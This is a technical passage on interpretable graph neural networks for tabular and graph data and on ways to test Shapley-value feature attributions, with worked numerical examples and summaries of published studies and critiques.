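IGNNet works best with numerical features. Its yes-or-no coding expands the 120 features of a speed-dating dataset into 500 nodes, and ordinary correlation is a poor measure for categories. Alkhatib and Boström (2024), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Heterogeneous Tabular Data*, address both problems with IGNH, whose proceedings version followed in 2025. IGNH keeps one node per categorical feature and learns a representation for each category, with a separate code for missing values. It also chooses the measure of association by feature type:

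- Two numerical features: ordinary (Pearson) correlation.
- A numerical and a categorical feature: the correlation with each category separately, then an average of the significant ones.
- Two categorical features: Kendall's rank correlation.

An edge now requires a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level, instead of one above a minimum strength. This prevents a graph with no edges when all correlations are weak, but it excludes very few edges in a large dataset. With the 512,413 training rows of the airline data, a correlation of 0.003 is significant. Kendall's measure also assumes that values have an order, but the numerical codes for categories such as car brands are in an arbitrary order.

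On 30 datasets, half of them mainly categorical, IGNH had the best average rank. It was significantly better than random forests and TabNet, but not significantly better than XGBoost. One of its largest gains over tree ensembles was on a poker dataset, where its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.907 for XGBoost. On 15 mainly numerical datasets, IGNH and IGNNet did not differ significantly. Alkhatib and Boström repeated the KernelSHAP comparison and again reported rising curves, so their claim that the scores are the same as the Shapley values goes further than the evidence.

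### Why a node's score can carry another feature's effect

Message passing mixes the features before the network scores them. Suppose a model has two linked features but its prediction is always x1, so x2 has no effect. A single layer with a self-loop weight of 0.8 and an edge weight of 0.2, and no activation function, gives these node values:

node 1 = 0.8·x1 + 0.2·x2

node 2 = 0.2·x1 + 0.8·x2

The only readout weights that turn these into x1 for every input are 4/3 and −1/3. The second node needs a negative weight to cancel the x2 in the first node's value.

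| Input (x1, x2) | Prediction | Node scores | Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.07 and −0.07 | 1 and 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.27 and −0.27 | 0 and 0 |

The scores add up to the prediction in every row, but the irrelevant feature never receives zero.

An example from the IGNNet paper shows the same effect in a trained network. In data on telephone customers, daily charge and daily minutes have a correlation above 0.99. Alkhatib and colleagues lowered one customer's charge but kept the minutes the same, and the predicted probability that the customer would leave fell from 0.565 to 0.297. The score for the charge fell by 0.34, and the score for minutes fell by 0.49. The log odds fell by 1.12 in total, so less than a third of the effect appeared in the charge's own score.

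A heavier self-loop reduces the mixing. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05 in the two-feature example, the scores at (1, 1) would be 1.06 and −0.06. But the mixing accumulates over layers. If 80% of a node's value stays at the node in each layer, only about 26% will have stayed there throughout six layers, ignoring activation functions and the connections that skip layers. Alkhatib and colleagues also found that self-loops above 90% made IGNNet significantly less accurate. On Madelon, the AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.717.

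Interactions between features are another source of ambiguity in the scores. In the running example, 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3, message passing can bring x3 to node 2, where the network can compute the whole product. Scores of 4, 6 and 0 then give the same prediction as 4, 3 and 3. IGNNet's training loss depends only on the prediction, so it is the same for both sets of scores. ViaSHAP adds its Shapley loss to remove this ambiguity.

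### TableGraphNet, the forerunner

In *Explainable Deep Modeling of Tabular Data using TableGraphNet*, Terejanu, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020) had already tried to give such scores some of the Shapley properties. Their design follows models in chemistry that predict a molecule's energy as a sum of contributions from its atoms. In TableGraphNet, small networks compute an edge value for every pair of features from the two features' values and identities. Other networks compute each feature's contribution from its edge values, and the prediction is the sum of the contributions plus a bias term.

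Because the model sums the feature contributions and a bias, the contributions always add up to the output minus the bias, which is efficiency relative to the bias. A feature with a missing value contributes zero because the networks that process it have no bias terms. This is weaker than the null-player property, because a feature that is present but has no effect can still receive a nonzero contribution.

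The architecture does not guarantee consistency, so Terejanu and colleagues tested for it on images of handwritten digits, using 64 pixels as features. After ordinary training, the contributions met 86% of about 3.1 million consistency conditions. Training with random pixels marked as missing raised this to 96% without reducing accuracy. The test did not measure how far the contributions were from the Shapley values.

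TableGraphNet was as accurate as an ordinary neural network, or more accurate, on most of 11 small prediction tasks. It was most clearly worse on ship propulsion, where its error was 0.25 compared with 0.01, and on white wine ratings. The learned edges do not explain the data. According to *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025), graph methods for tables do not explicitly train their graphs to match the true relations between features.

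### Graph Neural Additive Networks

Another solution is to forbid the mixing. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, extend generalised additive models to real graphs. Their network, GNAN, learns one curve f_k for each feature k and one curve ρ for distance. The score for node i is

Σ_j Σ_k ρ(1/(1 + d_ij)) · f_k(x_jk) / N_i(d_ij)

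Here x_jk is feature k of node j, d_ij is the number of steps between nodes i and j, and N_i(d) is the number of nodes at distance d from i. Dividing by N_i(d) turns the sum over equally distant nodes into an average. A link function then turns the node's score into a prediction. For a graph prediction, GNAN adds up the scores of all nodes before applying the link function.

Suppose the path A–B–C has one feature per node, each equal to 1. If f(x) = 4x and ρ is 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at distances 0, 1 and 2, the score for A is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Setting B's feature to zero lowers the score by 2, whatever the values at A and C.

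No term contains two feature values, so the Shapley values can be computed without sampling. When the graph is fixed and the features are the players, a feature's Shapley value before the link function is applied is its distance weight times f_k(x) − f_k(b), where b is the baseline value. This formula does not apply to games that delete nodes or edges, because deletions change the distances.

Users can plot the curves and see the complete model. In a GNAN trained to detect molecules that cause mutations, the plots show one value for each of 14 atom types and an influence that declines with distance. If the model has an element's effect backwards, a chemist who knows the true effect can spot the error before using the model. Checking the plots becomes harder with many features. A model for a citation network with 500 word features and three classes has 1,500 feature curves to inspect.

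### Where the restriction costs accuracy

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared GNAN with six other graph networks on 13 tasks, and GNAN came first or second on nine. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Tolokers, where it gives AUC.

| Task | GNAN | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Tolokers, banned crowd workers | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ogb-arxiv, paper topics | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| PubMed, paper topics | 86.9 | 88.4 |
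| Cora, paper topics | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Mutagenicity, molecules | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| NCI1, molecules | 76.9 | 80.5 |

GNAN also had the lowest average error on three tasks that involve predicting molecular properties from distant atoms. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but the gap on NCI1 is larger.

The restriction can matter for molecules because, in GNAN, a nitrogen atom's contribution depends on its position in the graph but not on whether its neighbours are oxygen or hydrogen. The network therefore cannot learn that nitrogen is harmful only as part of a nitro group. An additive model likewise cannot fit the product x2·x3 in the running example.

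*Evaluating Graph Neural Additive Networks for Multi-Label Node Classification* (Vlas, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapts GNAN to nodes with several labels. It compares a network of authors, where connected nodes usually share labels, with a network of proteins, where they usually do not. The measure is average precision, which is 1 when every node with a given label ranks above every node without it.

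| Method | Authors | Proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the graph | 0.350 | 0.148 |
| GNAN | 0.850 | 0.160 |
| GCN | 0.893 | 0.210 |
| DeepWalk | 0.585 | 0.229 |

GNAN's distance curve fell steeply on the author network and was similar across runs. On the protein network it was flat and unstable, so it is not reliable enough to interpret there.

Vlas expected the protein network to be harder because complex feature interactions might matter more there, but the result does not establish that cause. DeepWalk, which learns from random walks and ignores node features, did best on the proteins, so treating all nodes at the same distance alike may have hurt GNAN more than missing feature interactions did. Disagreement between neighbours does not fully explain the result either, since GNAN did well on Tolokers and on another network where connected nodes often have different labels. Vlas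 also used default settings and took the other methods' results from an earlier benchmark.

### Choosing between the three

IGNNet and IGNH scores suit a user who wants to see how the network added up its prediction and needs the answer immediately. IGNNet took 4 to 11 milliseconds per row. The scores are less suited to telling a loan applicant how much their debts mattered, because the score for income may include part of that effect. A user can test for this by changing one feature and checking whether the other features' scores change. If they do, KernelSHAP can estimate the Shapley values of the same network.

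An additive model is preferable when an auditor has to inspect the whole model and an unrestricted network is no more accurate on held-out data. It can be an ordinary generalised additive model for tables or GNAN for graphs. If the unrestricted network is clearly more accurate, the additive model is probably missing interactions or, on a graph, differences between equally distant nodes. A post hoc Shapley estimate is then the better choice, as it is for any model already in use. An explainer such as GNNShap can also give credit to individual edges, unlike GNAN's feature contributions.

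## Testing an attribution before relying on it

An attribution can mislead its user in three ways. The numbers can be poor estimates of the Shapley values. The Shapley values can be exact but reflect how the model responds to unrealistic inputs. Or they can describe the model well and still not answer the user's question, such as whether a higher income would have got a loan approved. An attribution that passes a test for one of these problems can still have the others.

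### Measuring the error of an estimate

When the exact Shapley values are known, an analyst can compare an estimate with them in several ways. The mean squared error averages the squared differences over the players, and the maximum error is the largest difference for any one player. The ViaSHAP tests used cosine similarity and Spearman's rank correlation, neither of which depends on the scale of the values.

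| Estimate | Mean squared error | Maximum error | Cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.994 | 0.2 |
| 5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | 6.33 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 3, 0.5, 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.967 | 1 |

The first estimate swaps the second and fourth features, but its cosine is almost perfect because the largest share dominates the calculation. The second has a perfect cosine and ranking but leaves half of the total unassigned. The third ranks the features correctly but has a lower cosine than the first. It makes the second feature's share three times too large, so even the cosine similarities above 0.94 that ViaSHAP reached on most datasets do not rule out sizeable errors.

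A user who reports a ranking should check the rank correlation. One who reports amounts should check the maximum error, because the mean squared error can be small even when one player's share is badly wrong. With 100 players, an error of 1 unit in one share and none in the others gives a mean squared error of only 0.01.

### Provable bounds for neural networks

These comparisons need exact values, which are hard to obtain for a neural network with more than about 20 features. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute lower and upper bounds that are certain to contain the exact value. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, groups coalitions into branches, each of which fixes some features as present and others as absent and leaves the rest open. It passes ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer to bound the output across the whole branch without running every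 coalition in it.

In the running example, f = 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3, feature 2 adds 6 if feature 3 is present and nothing otherwise. Before any split, we know only that its share lies between 0 and 6. Splitting the coalitions by whether they contain feature 3 gives two branches, each with half of the Shapley weight. Feature 2 adds 0 in one branch and 6 in the other, so its share is 3. The algorithm doesn't need to split on feature 1. In general, a branch with s fixed features, r of them present, has total weight 1/((s + 1)·C(s,r)).

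Boetius and colleagues used the marginal removal rule with 100 background rows and a time limit of ten minutes. The table gives median times for ten predictions on five of their datasets. "Within 10%" means that every exact share differs from the midpoint of its bounds by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | All coalitions | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
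| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Cars | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

Running time depends on more than the number of features. VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. Bounds within 10% can also be too wide for a ranking. If the output is 10 and two shares have bounds of 2 to 4 and 3 to 5, either could be larger.

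The networks in the main tabular tests were small, with one to three hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each. In a separate test on the mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, up to a layer of 32,768 neurons. But nearly all the networks in this test classified the mushrooms perfectly, so the larger ones may have learned functions as simple as those the smaller ones learned. VeriSHAP also found exact values for 64 image patches in 34 seconds, because the convolutional network's output was constant over many coalitions.

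With the exact values, Boetius and colleagues could compare estimators on neural networks with more input features than before. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while the accuracy of the tree version of Regression MSR varied widely across datasets. They did not test GNNs. For a GNN, an analyst can choose a few predictions with at most 12 players, compute the exact Shapley values by evaluating every coalition, and compare them with the estimates.

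### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the highest-ranked features affect the output. A deletion test removes features in order, from the highest share to the lowest, and records the output after each step. A fast fall in the output is a good result. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, so a fast rise is good.

In the running example, the exact shares are 4, 3 and 3, so feature 1 comes first. The table compares this order with one that starts with feature 2.

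| Order | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10, 6, 0, 0 | 4 | 0, 4, 4, 10 | 4.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 10, 4, 0, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 0, 4, 10 | 3.5 |

The order that contradicts the Shapley values does better on deletion, because removing feature 2 removes the whole interaction. The correct order does better on insertion, because feature 2 adds nothing until feature 3 is present. A method can therefore score better on a deletion test even though its Shapley values are less accurate. The test can still detect a ranking that does no better than chance, if the analyst also removes random feature sets of the same size for comparison.

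### Fidelity on graphs

Graph researchers usually score a selected part of the graph, such as the ten highest-ranked nodes, with two measures:

- Fidelity+ is the prediction for the full graph minus the prediction without the selected part. A high value means that the selected part was necessary.
- Fidelity− is the prediction for the full graph minus the prediction with only the selected part. A value near zero means that the selected part was sufficient.

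Selecting the whole graph gives a perfect Fidelity−, so comparisons make sense only between selections of the same size. The comparisons also depend on the mask. On the path A–B–C, the two-layer GNN predicted 5 for node A. The table gives the scores of B and C as explanations of that prediction, with A always present.

| Selected node | Mask | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | baseline features, edges kept | 2 | 1 |
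| B | absent nodes isolated | 4 | 1 |
| C | baseline features, edges kept | 1 | 2 |
| C | absent nodes isolated | 1 | 4 |

Isolating nodes doubles B's Fidelity+, although the network and the explanation are unchanged. A benchmark that isolates nodes will give higher scores to explainers that assign more importance to nodes that connect others.

Masking can also create graphs unlike those in the training data, such as a molecule in which a carbon atom has too few bonds. If removing a nitro group lowers the prediction, the cause may be the loss of the group or the fact that the remaining molecule is unlike any in the training data.

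If the explainer and the test use the same mask, both have this fault, and the test can appear to confirm a wrong attribution. Removing other connected groups of the same size provides a control. If removing them lowers the prediction just as much, the high Fidelity+ is not evidence for the selected group. An even better test is to replace the selected group with another that fits chemically.

### Planted motifs as ground truth

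Synthetic benchmarks build the correct answer into the data, so an attribution can be tested without masking. In BA-2Motifs, each random graph has either a five-node house or a five-node ring attached, and the motif determines the label. The usual test is to count how many of the selected nodes belong to the motif.

The label depends on the motif, but the network may use only part of it. A house contains a triangle and a ring does not, so a network could classify a graph by the triangle alone. An explanation that selects the triangle's three nodes would then be complete, but the benchmark would count only three of the house's five nodes as found. The same network would predict "ring" whenever it found no triangle, without using the ring's nodes as positive evidence. An explainer that highlights the whole ring would still score well, even though it misrepresents how the network made the prediction.

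High test accuracy does not rule this out, since a network that relies on triangles can be almost perfectly accurate. Before using a motif as ground truth, an analyst should alter parts of it and of the surrounding graph, and check which changes affect the prediction. A hand-built network with known weights, like the one on the path A–B–C, is safer because its exact shares are known.

How well an explainer scores in published benchmarks can also depend on the measure. GStarX, for example, did poorly in the MAGE tests, which used known chemical groups, but well in its own earlier tests, which measured changes in the prediction. A good result on one measure therefore does not show that an explainer is better in general.

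### Inferring how the prediction would change

Even an exact Shapley value may not show an applicant what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some common inferences from attributions are no more reliable than guessing without further assumptions about the model.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction, and in a model without interactions, each feature must receive the attribution it would receive in a model of its own. Marginal Shapley values have both properties. The theorem also assumes that some baseline values lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.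 Neural networks of moderate size are usually flexible enough.

A model with one feature shows why the result holds. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the share is f(1) − f(0). Both f = x and f = 4x − 3x² give a share of 1, but raising x slightly from 1 increases the first output and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a flexible model class contains such a pair for any two local behaviours a user wants to tell apart. Any rule that answers from the share alone must give both models the same answer, so its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, no better than a coin flip.

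Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside the worst case, including in trained networks. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, they prove that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was more sensitive to small changes in that feature than to small changes in 80% of the others. Using Shapley values to answer these questions was close to random guessing in almost all of the tests. Gradients, which measure the slope at the input directly, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

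The experiment on raising or lowering a feature is weaker evidence than the theorem, because it relies on the rule that a larger share is a sign that raising the feature increases the output. This rule fails even for linear models. If a score rises with income and an applicant earns less than average, the marginal share of income is negative, although earning more would raise the score. Dividing the share by the difference between the applicant's income and the mean would recover the slope. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that practitioners use the experiment's rule, so the experiment measures how reliable a common practice is.

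The theorem shows that a user who wants to know the effect of a change should make the change and run the model again, but it does not make Shapley values wrong as a division of the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 from changes of up to 0.05. By this formula, five random changes to one feature have about a 92% chance of detecting the effect. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs.

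### Irrelevant features with large shares

Huang and Marques-Silva began another line of criticism with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a set of features an explanation if fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and dropping any of them would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. They look for models in which an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

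*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns 1 whenever x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, it returns −0.5 when x2 is 0 and 1.5 when x2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), x1 = 1 guarantees the prediction of 1, so x2 is irrelevant. The second column gives the usual game, in which v(S) is the average output.

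| Features present | Average output | Probability that the output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shares of features 1 and 2 | 0 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |

In the usual game, feature 1 raises the average by 0.25 when it joins first and lowers it by 0.25 when it joins second. These effects cancel, so feature 1 receives zero and the irrelevant feature receives the whole amount.

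*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. In a decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the only irrelevant feature has the largest share in absolute value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output cannot change abruptly. These results show that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in models that people use.

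A defender of the usual game can reject the definition of relevance, because feature 2 affects the average output when x1 is unknown. It is therefore not a null player, and the calculation correctly divides the output's difference from the average among the features. The critics partly agree. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the failures to the choice of game and keep the Shapley value.

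Their remedy replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same (or close enough, for a numerical output) and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows this game, in which feature 1 receives the entire attribution. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes the change as a workaround for some of the limitations. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a further redefinition and reports that it removes all the known failures. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) builds a game from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change the prediction.

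A user can easily try the remedy by wrapping the model in a function that returns 1 or 0 and running KernelSHAP as before. But the new shares no longer measure amounts of the model's output. In the running example with coin-flip features, the output is 10 only if all three features are 1, so the redefined game gives each feature an equal share of about 0.29 and hides the difference between feature 1's own effect and the interaction. The redefined game helps explain what kept a decision the same, but it can't tell an applicant how many points of a 32% default risk came from debts.

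### What the axioms do not secure

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the axioms do not guarantee a useful measure of importance. Its clearest example is a product of independent features that each average zero. With two features and an input of (10, 1), the prediction is 10 and each feature receives 5, because every coalition except the full one has a value of zero. The shares would be the same for (1, 10). This is a fair division of something that neither feature produces alone, but it does not reflect how differently the features affect the output. At (10, 1), raising the second feature by 1 adds 10, while raising the first by 1 adds only 1.

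Another objection is that the axioms do not determine what should count as a player. Suppose features A and B produce 6 together and nothing separately, so each gets a share of 3. If the dataset also contains an exact copy of B, the conditional removal rule gives A a share of 4, and B and its copy 1 each. The model makes the same predictions, but A now appears twice as important as B and its copy together. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list the copy would therefore reach different conclusions. Treating B and its copy as one player restores the equal shares of 3, but the analyst has to know that they belong together.

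Strongly correlated features cause a similar problem when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a credit model trained 20 times with different random seeds, in which income can rank first about half the time and the ratio of debt to income the other half. The paper proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. The Shapley values are still correct for each model, and the paper recommends an ensemble method that allows ties. An applicant refused by one model still needs an explanation of that model, but a researcher studying borrowers in general should compare several.

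### Evidence from users

Mathematical tests cannot establish whether an explanation helps anyone. Kumar and colleagues review several studies of this question, with discouraging results. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including the SHAP package. Many misunderstood what the values represented but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

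Two other studies suggest caution. In fieldwork at a company, Passi and Jackson (2018) saw managers accept a model as useful because its most important features matched their expectations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that people could more easily predict the outputs of a simple model whose workings they could see, but were worse at noticing its large mistakes. That experiment did not test Shapley values, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

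In Lundberg and Lee's early study, people often divided credit as the Shapley value does. That finding does not contradict these results, because the study tested whether the division seemed natural, whereas Weerts and colleagues tested whether explanations improved judgements. A team that plans to show shares to loan officers should give some officers only the prediction and others the prediction with its explanation, then compare how many wrong predictions each group catches.

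### A short list of checks

| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Repeat the estimate with another random seed | The sample of coalitions is too small |
| Compare with exact values or provable bounds on small cases | The estimator is inaccurate or the code has an error |
| Repeat with another removal rule or mask | The result depends on how the analyst treats absent players |
| Remove the top players, and random sets of the same size | If the effects are similar, the ranking has not identified the players that matter most |
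| Change one feature and run the model again | The share is a poor guide to the effect of that change |
| Retrain the model with another seed | The explanation applies to one model and may not describe the data |
| Give users a task with and without the explanation | The explanation does not help with that task, even if its values are exact |
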